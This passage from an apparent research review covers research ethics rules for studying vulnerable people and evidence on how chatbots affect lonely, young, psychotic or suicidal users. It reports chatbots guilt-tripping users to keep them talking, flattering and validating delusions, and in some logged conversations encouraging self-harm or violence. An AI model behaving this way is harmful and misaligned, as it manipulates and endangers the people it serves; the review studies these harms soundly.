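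More often, trials exclude cognitively impaired people as a side effect of their design. Feldman, Bosett and colleagues (2014), in *Where are persons with intellectual disabilities in medical research?*, examined 300 randomly chosen trials from leading medical journals. Only 2% clearly included people with intellectual disabilities, and more than 90% had designs that automatically kept them out, for example because of how researchers obtained consent. Feldman and colleagues estimated that simple changes in procedure would have let at least 70% of the trials include them.

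### What the rules require

The American rules grew out of a scandal. In 1972, a journalist revealed that the US Public Health Service had observed about 400 Black men with syphilis for four decades without treating them. Congress set up a commission on research ethics, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to do so. Beneficence means minimizing harm and maximizing benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The commissioners worried mostly that researchers would pick people who were easy to find and control. For instance, doctors at the Willowbrook State School in New York had deliberately given hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. But the justice principle also counts against leaving a group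 out of research that could help it.

The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that the US government funds or conducts. It doesn't bind a company that takes no federal money, although the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Many companies use ethics boards anyway. Google DeepMind has its own, chaired by independent academics, while MIT and OpenAI used a commercial board in the United States.

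An ethics board's review depends heavily on whether a study poses more than minimal risk. A risk is minimal if the expected harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine medical or psychological tests. The Common Rule also singles out people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. When such people are likely to take part, the rule requires the board to make sure the study has additional safeguards, but not to exclude them. Its examples don't include lonely, bereaved or depressed people unless their condition impairs their ability to decide.

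Children have a further set of protections:

| Study with children | What the board may do |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | Approve it, usually with one parent's permission and the child's own agreement |
| More than minimal risk, but a prospect of direct benefit to the child | Approve it if the benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives |
| Slightly more than minimal risk and no direct benefit | Approve it only if it is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has, usually with both parents' permission |
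| Any other study | Refer it to the US health secretary, who may allow it after consulting experts |

Because an experiment on manipulation doesn't benefit the people who take part, it would have to stay within minimal risk for ordinary teenagers. A short conversation in which a chatbot argues for a longer school day could meet that limit, but one in which it tries to make a lonely teenager feel guilty for logging off probably could not. If the teenagers had a diagnosed anxiety disorder and the study were about that disorder, an ethics board could allow slightly more risk.

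### People who can't consent

Adults usually have to consent for themselves. Under the Common Rule, a legally authorised representative can consent for someone who lacks the capacity to consent. State law determines who qualifies as a representative, and many states have no law written for research. The federal government proposed special protections for people in mental institutions in 1978 but never adopted them. So a researcher who wants to include people with advanced dementia has to work out the rules state by state.

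The law in England and Wales is more specific. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults are presumed to have capacity, which is assessed separately for each decision. A person with mild dementia may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide whether to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. If someone can't consent, researchers may include her only in a study connected with her condition, and only if they couldn't do the study equally well with people who can consent. They must consult someone who cares for her and withdraw her if she seems to object. If the study won't benefit her, the risk to her must be negligible.

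The 2016 international guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), prepared with the World Health Organization, go furthest towards inclusion. Under them, researchers must include children, and adults who can't consent, in health research unless there is a good scientific reason not to. If a study offers these participants no benefit, the risk must be minimal, or only slightly higher if the research has compelling social value. CIOMS also advises against treating whole groups as vulnerable, and recommends looking at what makes a particular person vulnerable, much as Xu and colleagues do for chatbot users. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, so a researcher who ignores them mostly risks criticism.

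### Boards seldom demand exclusion

These rules rarely require a board to exclude a group. A board can't approve a risky study of healthy children that offers them no benefit, and in England and Wales it can't let researchers enrol people who lack the capacity to consent in a study that would work just as well without them. For suicidal adults, people with psychosis, and older people with mild memory loss, the rules mostly require safeguards.

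Ethics boards do approve studies of vulnerable people. In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*, an ethics committee in Warsaw allowed researchers to offer hospital patients with schizophrenia sessions with a chatbot called Terabot. Psychiatrists had confirmed the diagnoses, and the patients were stable and lived on a ward with staff and daily therapy. A mistake by the chatbot was therefore much less dangerous than it would have been for someone alone at home. But the study can't show what happens to people with schizophrenia who use chatbots without support and who may be acutely psychotic.

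Researchers can also include people at moderate risk outside a hospital ward. Jaroszewski led a study of 80 people in a trial of a smartphone therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Suicidal thoughts are common in people with this disorder. The trial excluded only those who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past month. Jaroszewski reports that 40% of the participants had a history of suicidality, so a stricter rule could have excluded them. Other researchers have gone further and enrolled young adults with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts in a small trial of a therapy app, alongside their usual care.

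Three-quarters of digital therapy trials still exclude suicidal people, and one likely reason is that excluding them makes approval easier. In the United States, a study that involves only a brief, harmless task can qualify for an exemption from full review if the participants are adults, but not if they are children. A protocol that includes suicidal people needs an emergency plan, clinicians on call, and often a discussion by the full board. A research team with one year of funding can save months by adding a line to its exclusion criteria before it applies for approval.

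It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a board never sees the study the researchers might have proposed. The poor reporting Jaroszewski and colleagues found suggests habit, since researchers who had weighed the risks would presumably have had a cut-off to report. But some teams may have had good reasons and not written them down.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

Some researchers avoid suicidal participants, or avoid asking about suicide at all, because they fear the question might give someone the idea. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, a randomised experiment with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. All the students filled in two surveys, two days apart, and for half of them the first survey included questions about suicide.

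Students who got the questions were no more distressed afterwards than those who did not, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts two days later. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who got the questions seemed less distressed. Students who had attempted suicide before seemed less suicidal if they got the questions.

Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, some at high risk. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among participants who were asked about suicide. Most of the studies were too small to rule out a rare bad reaction, but they leave little reason to omit the question from a study of chatbots. Researchers who ask it take on a duty to respond to the answers, which may be the greater obstacle for a team without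 clinicians.

These findings apply only to questions. They don't show that it would be safe for a chatbot to manipulate a suicidal person, or even to argue with one.

### Protection or evidence

Researchers have good reasons to keep some people out of some studies. A suicidal person needs care, and a trial may assign him to a group that gets no treatment for weeks. A small team can't respond to a message at three in the morning. A company also has to consider who will be blamed if a participant dies, even if the product had nothing to do with it. Excluding some people also makes the group more uniform, so an average effect is easier to detect.

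Excluding a group from trials can harm that group. In 1977, after the thalidomide disaster, American regulators advised companies to leave women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, and they did not reverse this until 1993. The policy protected foetuses from untested drugs, but it left doctors knowing less about how the drugs they prescribed affected women. Similarly, if chatbot trials leave out suicidal people who use chatbots anyway, researchers will know less about how chatbots affect them.

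Chatbots make this problem worse in one respect. Excluding a patient from a drug trial usually keeps him from taking the experimental drug, but a person with psychosis who is excluded from a chatbot study can still use a chatbot at any time. Taking part in a study, with screening and someone to call, could well be safer for him than his ordinary use. The rules are also stricter for researchers than for companies. A company can release a new version of its chatbot to millions of people without consulting an ethics board, while a university researcher who wants to test the same version on 50 teenagers needs a board's approval and usually their parents' permission.

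These arguments are strongest for studies of chatbots that might help their participants. Someone with suicidal thoughts may benefit from a therapy app, and in one analysis of a 301-person trial of depression apps, the apps worked about as well for people who began with suicidal thoughts as for the others. A manipulation experiment offers participants no such benefit. Learning how easily chatbots mislead people with dementia about money might help them as a group, but the people in the experiment would only have been misled.

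Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report for their view that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. To test a model that behaved more aggressively than they thought acceptable with real people, they had language models play the participants. The four simulated participants differed only in how much they knew about the topic and how much they resisted. None was written as lonely, young or confused, and a model playing a confused person may not respond as a confused person would.

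The Belmont commissioners also noted that people can't avoid harm without learning what is harmful, and that finding out may expose someone to risk. Deliberately harming a participant is different from exposing her to a risk she has accepted and researchers are monitoring. The antidepressant trials exposed thousands of young adults to a drug that made a few of them suicidal. Hardly anyone would call those trials unethical, because the drug was meant to help and the researchers did not know in advance that it would harm some of them.

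By the same reasoning, researchers could learn about rare harms from trials of chatbots meant to help, as long as the trials include vulnerable people and record what goes wrong, but they could not run an experiment designed to find out how far a chatbot can push a suicidal person.

Between these cases, much depends on whose daily life the definition of minimal risk refers to. Suppose a fifteen-year-old already talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening. If the standard is his own daily life, ten supervised minutes with the same chatbot add almost no risk, and a board could easily approve the study. Those ten minutes might exceed minimal risk if the standard is the daily life of an average healthy child. American advisory bodies have generally preferred the second reading, because the first would let researchers expose children to more danger the more dangerous their lives already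 were. That reason is sound when the study adds a new risk, such as a drug, but weaker when the researchers only observe something the child does every night, since turning him away doesn't make his evenings any safer.

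## What do studies show about lonely users and young users?

Lonely people are more likely than others to use chatbots for company, and people who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier. Neither pattern shows that a chatbot affects a lonely person more than anyone else. Researchers have rarely compared a chatbot's effect on lonely adults with its effect on others, and there is even less evidence on children.

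### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial is a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI, which 981 adults completed. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three kinds of topic. Participants either typed, spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to a warmer, more expressive voice. Within each mode, some could talk about anything, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

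People were required to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and averaged 5.3. The lightest user averaged about one minute and the heaviest almost 28, and a minority used it far more than was typical. Over four weeks, the average person spent about two and a half hours with it and the heaviest user 13. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening passes 13 hours within a week.

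By the end of the study, participants were less lonely and socialised less with other people, but both changes were tiny. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused them, because no group went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain them.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not account for the breakup.

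Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the mode and the topic. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent. However, they compared people with the same daily use, which the assignment itself had changed. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed averaged 4.4. Someone who typed for 6.2 minutes was therefore keener than most of the typing group, while someone who spoke for 6.2 minutes was typical of the expressive voice group. Matching people on minutes compares different kinds of people and loses the benefit of random assignment. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, an app company's summary of the research, reports that the assigned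 conditions made no significant difference, which is the safer conclusion.

Fang and colleagues also found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoided their own emotions, ended up lonelier. People who had used companion apps before became more dependent, as did older participants, although the trial included no minors. These traits are not moderators in the strict sense, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. The data show who was lonelier after a month, but not whether ChatGPT had a larger effect on them.

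Fang and colleagues assigned conversation topics at random, so one of their results comes closer to showing a real difference in effect. Personal conversations, compared with open-ended ones, seemed to reduce socialising among people who already socialised little (p = 0.02). But they tested many such combinations, and a few would reach that level by chance.

A companion study by Phang and colleagues shows that comparing people who chose voice with people who chose text can be misleading. When the researchers ran their classifiers on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. Much of the difference outside the trial was therefore probably due to who chose voice or what they used it for. Phang and colleagues also found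 that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. This shows that exposure is concentrated, which is one of the four routes to concentrated harm, but not that these users were harmed.

### Companionship and self-disclosure

ChatGPT is mostly a general assistant, while Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

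Only 11.8% of the users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Zhang and colleagues therefore measured companionship in three ways. They then asked whether it went with lower well-being, and whether that link was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensively or disclosed more about themselves:

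| Measure of companionship | Link with well-being | Change in the link with more intensive use | Change in the link with more self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it as main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Described the chatbot as a companion | −0.32 | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of companionship in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | Not estimated |

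People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being on all three measures. The study's most striking result, a stronger link among people who disclosed a lot, appeared with only one of them. More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the two survey-based analyses, so heavy use alone is not a bad sign.

These findings are correlational, since Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once. Unhappy people may look for companionship and have more troubles to disclose. The donated chats suggest that many users had troubles to disclose. Among conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 61% included emotional distress and 18% included suicidal thoughts.

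People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them, so their exposure was greater. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use was more negatively associated with well-being in this group, but the confidence interval was wide enough to allow a difference about as large as the association itself.

In the study covered by Stanford HAI's news article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, people with small social networks had lower well-being, but the regressions suggest that the more intensive chatbot users among them were, if anything, better off. One standard deviation more intensive use was associated with well-being 0.25 points higher for someone with an average network, 0.36 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and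 0.14 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. The news article instead reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. The regressions don't show that chatbots helped these people.

In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to stay involved, and those still involved a year later spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. Along this path, the estimated effect of early involvement on later well-being was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured later involvement, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The 63% of participants who did not return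 may have included those who were doing worst or had lost interest.

### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

Randomised trials can answer this better than surveys. Moen summarises five experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran with companion chatbots. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran with new students. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested the companion app Replika, and *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three small trials of AI agents, possibly including robots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues took chatbots away from people who already used them.

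| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, longest study | 922 people for a week | Sessions of about 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, or a control condition | Less lonely after the chatbot on four of seven days |
| Li and colleagues | Nearly 300 first-semester students for two weeks | AI companion, texting a fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | Only those who texted a student became less lonely |
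| Replika trial | Adults for three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect on social health |
| Pooled trials with older adults | 190 people | AI agent or control condition | No significant change in loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users for two weeks | No AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day | Less lonely without AI, by 0.10 standard deviations |

The positive and negative results come from different measures of loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt right after a session, and found that the chatbot helped about as much as talking to a person and more than watching YouTube. Li and colleagues gave students a standard loneliness questionnaire before and after the two weeks. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely right after a session without changing how lonely they feel in general.

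Some of the null results are also weak. With about 100 students per group, Li and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between the AI companion and the journal, unless adjusting for starting scores made the estimate more precise. For the older adults, the confidence interval runs from a very large benefit to a large harm, so the three trials provide almost no evidence on whether such agents help.

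The study by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to having a group without a chatbot. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical questions, and the researchers blocked more than thirty AI assistants on participants' computers. People who went without for two weeks saw more people in person and felt more supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

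This is randomised evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier on average, though participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel more sociable. It doesn't cover people who would turn down $40 a week to give up AI, who may be the most dependent. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 66% of the control group answered that survey, compared with 76% of those who had given up AI for two weeks. If the people who stopped answering differed between the groups, this result could be misleading.

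Zhao and colleagues also found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but people who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more. If each extra hour with a chatbot added to loneliness, the heavy daily users should have benefited most. This is some evidence against a causal reading of the MIT and OpenAI correlation, although daily use was self-reported and everyone in the trial was a fairly regular user. The effect of account age may reflect years of exposure, or early adopters may differ from other people.

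Longer studies without random assignment suggest that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. Moen reports that Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but their use didn't predict a further loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe these analyses as exploratory.

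A study of 1,200 Chinese college students, also in Moen's summary, is one of the few to examine which users benefit. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. The benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people. If this holds up, chatbots help isolated students least. But the students chose their own chatbot use, so the study shows that the correlation varies between groups, and the effect of chatbots may or may not vary in the same way.

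Researchers have also randomised how a chatbot behaves with adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotions or claiming to have had personal experiences. According to Zhao and colleagues, this work found limited evidence of any change in psychological well-being.

### Attachment and addiction

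News reports often describe heavy users as attached or addicted to their chatbots. In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined whether research supports these descriptions. They concluded that 12 studies of robots and chatbots did not show attachment or addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

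In psychology, a person with an attachment bond wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not an addiction by itself. Impram and colleagues found that researchers often blurred these ideas and grouped very different technologies together.

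The review doesn't rule out chatbot addiction. It covered only 12 studies, and the researchers had lost the records of their original search, so they don't present the list as complete. Its main lesson is that a score on a dependence questionnaire is not a diagnosis. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, so the correlation between dependence and heavy use mostly concerns people at the low end of the scale, though a few could still have serious problems. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a wider review, reports that use resembling dependence is documented in some subgroups, but that nobody has yet measured how often chatbots cause it across the population.

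### Children and adolescents

Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. More than half already used chatbots, and in each classroom two to four children said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. These surveys measure use and preference, but they do not show how the chatbots affected the children or whether those who preferred AI were already lonely.

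Experiments with minors are scarce. In a 2025 study, Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 two versions of a conversation in which a chatbot responds to an everyday social problem. In one version the chatbot spoke like a committed friend, and in the other it made clear that it was not human and gave information. More adolescents preferred the friendly version. They found it more trustworthy and felt closer to it, but rated both versions as similarly helpful. Those who preferred the friendly version had, on average, worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety.

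The style of a chatbot changes how much adolescents trust it. The link with stress and poor relationships is a correlation. It most plausibly suggests that vulnerable adolescents have greater exposure, since they may seek out chatbots that act like friends. The participants only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show that these adolescents would be easier to influence in a conversation of their own.

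Researchers have more evidence about chatbots designed to help. Feng, Tian and colleagues collected 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*. Distress was 0.35 standard deviations lower among people given a chatbot than among those who were not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user was less distressed than about 64% of the control group. Healthy behaviour improved by a smaller 0.11 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against treating chatbots as generally harmful to young people.

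The review by Feng and colleagues is weaker evidence about minors, because it counted people aged 15 to 39 as adolescents and young adults. A trial qualified if more than half of its participants, or their average age, fell in that range, so a trial with only adults could qualify. The most consistent results came from chatbots that choose replies from a prepared set. The evidence was promising but inconclusive for chatbots that generate their own text, as ChatGPT does.

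None of these studies tested whether a chatbot can manipulate lonely or young people. Feng and colleagues included only chatbots meant to reduce distress or promote health, and Li and colleagues built theirs to be as supportive as possible. One of the few direct tests of manipulation by companion chatbots is a 2025 set of experiments by De Freitas and colleagues with 3,300 American adults. When users said goodbye and the chatbot tried to make them feel guilty or hinted that they would miss something, they engaged up to 14 times as much as they otherwise did. The experiments show that these replies keep adults talking longer, but not that lonely adults stay longer than others. A similar experiment with children would have to satisfy the stricter rules on research that offers a child no benefit.

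### Effects that differ from one teenager to the next

Research on social media faced the same problem earlier. Surveys found tiny average links between social media use and adolescents' well-being, while many parents and clinicians were sure that some teenagers were suffering. In 2020, Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues in the Netherlands sent 63 adolescents short questionnaires six times a day for a week, asking how much they had used social media and how they felt. They received 2,155 answers and could compare each teenager's answers from different moments.

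After browsing without posting, 46% of the adolescents tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% felt no different. A 2021 study of self-esteem by the same research group followed 387 adolescents for three weeks and collected almost 35,000 answers. The relation between social media use and self-esteem was zero or very small for 88% of them, positive for 4%, and negative for 8%. The average concealed these opposite results.

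These findings are still correlations, although they are measured within each person. A teenager may open Instagram because she is bored or upset, and her mood an hour later may reflect that boredom or distress. Comparing her with herself over time removes stable differences between people, such as income or personality, but not factors that change from hour to hour.

Chance is a second difficulty. The 63 adolescents gave about 34 answers each. If social media affected none of them, and researchers calculated a separate correlation for each one, more than half of the correlations would still be above 0.1 or below −0.1 by chance. Beyens, Valkenburg and colleagues used models that pull each person's estimate towards the average, which removes much of this noise, but each teenager's estimate remains uncertain. Sorting teenagers into those who feel better and those who feel worse hides that uncertainty.

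Niklas Johannes, Philipp Masur, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski made a broader version of this criticism. They argue that researchers want to know how effects vary in the population, and that describing individuals in a sample loses sight of this. They recommend first testing whether the data show that effects differ between people at all, then estimating how much of that variation is large enough to matter. After that, researchers should either look for traits that explain the variation or study single individuals in depth. This advice matters most for the adolescents who seem to be harmed. In the smaller Dutch study, the 10% who felt worse were about six teenagers, too few to work out what they had in common.

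## What is known about users in mental distress or with cognitive impairment?

Trials have included lonely adults but seldom people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal. Evidence about these people comes mostly from case reports, medical records and chat logs, which show that chatbots have sometimes encouraged delusions and self-harm. Researchers can't tell from these sources how often this happens, or how many of the people affected would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

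### Case reports and news reports

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite conflicting evidence. Mania brings abnormally high energy, little need for sleep and often grandiose ideas. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a young woman who became psychotic while using a chatbot heavily. Similar reports followed in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) and *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026).

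| Report | Patient | What happened with the chatbot | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Woman of 26 with no earlier psychosis | She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, and it told her she was not crazy | Lack of sleep, prescription stimulants |
| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Man of 19 in treatment for a first psychotic episode | He began to spend most evenings alone with it while his medication helped little | He was already ill |
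| Shah and Morrin | Man in his 30s with mania | It supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice | Drug use |
| Aquilina | Girl of 13 | Over thousands of messages, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers | A week without sleep, a fever and cold symptoms |

In each case, something besides the chatbot could at least partly explain the episode. Shah and Morrin judged that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main one. Doctors also tend to publish striking cases, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how common such episodes are.

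The larger counts come mostly from journalism. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles about 36 people who had a psychiatric crisis around the time they used a chatbot. The Decoder, citing a research paper on flattery by chatbots, reports nearly 300 documented cases of "AI psychosis" and at least 14 deaths. Nobody has checked all these cases medically.

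Lawsuits provide little evidence so far. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that alleged dependency, delusions and suicide. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that no court had ruled on such allegations, and that the allegations do not establish how common the harm is or what caused it.

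A count of chatbot users who died by suicide would mislead even if every case were accurate. Suppose chatbots have no effect on suicide, and a tenth of the people in a country talk to one in any given week. If 10,000 people there die by suicide in a year, about 1,000 of them will have talked to a chatbot in their last week. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them.

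In October 2026, the headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) said that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The article is about *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), which reviews earlier work and contains no new data. The paper says that companionship and mental health use has been "associated with" severe outcomes, including self-harm, and cites three earlier publications. It also cites evidence of benefit, such as Replika users who said the app had reduced their suicidal thoughts. Its main contribution is a theory of how simulated empathy and excessive agreement could reinforce harmful beliefs, which is not evidence that they do.

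Diel and colleagues included 119 articles on the mental health harms of chatbots, but only seven were mainly about psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh tested how chatbots respond to written scenarios.

### Searching medical records

Two studies of medical records cover far more patients than the case reports. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They found "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 variant spellings in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that 38 patients might have come to harm through a chatbot. Of the 38, eleven had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The notes of another 32 patients described seemingly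 constructive uses, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness.

The 38 patients were 0.07% of the total. The true share could be higher, because nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots, or lower, because cases counted even if the chatbot had only potentially contributed. In Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*, Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a reasonable precaution, but his study can't show what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot.

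Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They began with 215,712 mental health patients, kept those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted the 73 who remained into three groups:

- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis.
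- 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary things, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with eight of the 28 with delusions about AI and three of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but psychiatrists may also ask new patients more questions and so be more likely to hear about the chatbot. But few of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened were new to psychiatric care: 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

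The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each of these 28 cases. In 18 it was an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion. It was a catalyst in only three cases, bringing on new symptoms in previously healthy people. The last case fitted no category. The classifications are based on what clinicians wrote down, and Bergson and colleagues note that nobody has validated the rating system.

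Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases after it. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and the timing alone can't show whether GPT-4o or that growth explains the difference.

The two studies found similar rates. Vanderbilt recorded one case of chatbot-worsened psychosis for every 7,700 mental health patients, and the Danish services recorded one case of possibly chatbot-related delusions for every 4,900. At the Vanderbilt rate, a trial that followed 1,000 such patients would have only a 12% chance of including at least one case. Bergson and colleagues think their figure agrees with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. However, OpenAI's estimate includes people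 whose symptoms have nothing to do with chatbots, so the two figures measure different things.

### Chat logs from 19 users

Medical notes seldom record what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. Some participants answered a public call for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, others came through a support group, and journalists referred a few. The study excluded logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of users who stayed well. It can therefore describe these conversations, but it cannot show how often they occur or whether chatbots treat other users differently.

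A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, meaning flattering or excessively agreeable. Chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

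Two of the researchers checked by hand every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10%, or roughly seven messages. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or enabled violence, 17% and 33%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. The log can't show whether he would have survived without the chatbot, but some of its replies plainly failed people in danger.

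Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 such users to ask who was influencing whom. In their model, the chance that a user's next message is delusional depends on earlier delusional messages from both sides:

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α sets the user's baseline, z₁ tracks the user's own earlier delusional messages, and z₂ tracks the chatbot's. Each delusional message raises z₁ or z₂, which then fades from turn to turn. The β values measure the strength of each influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

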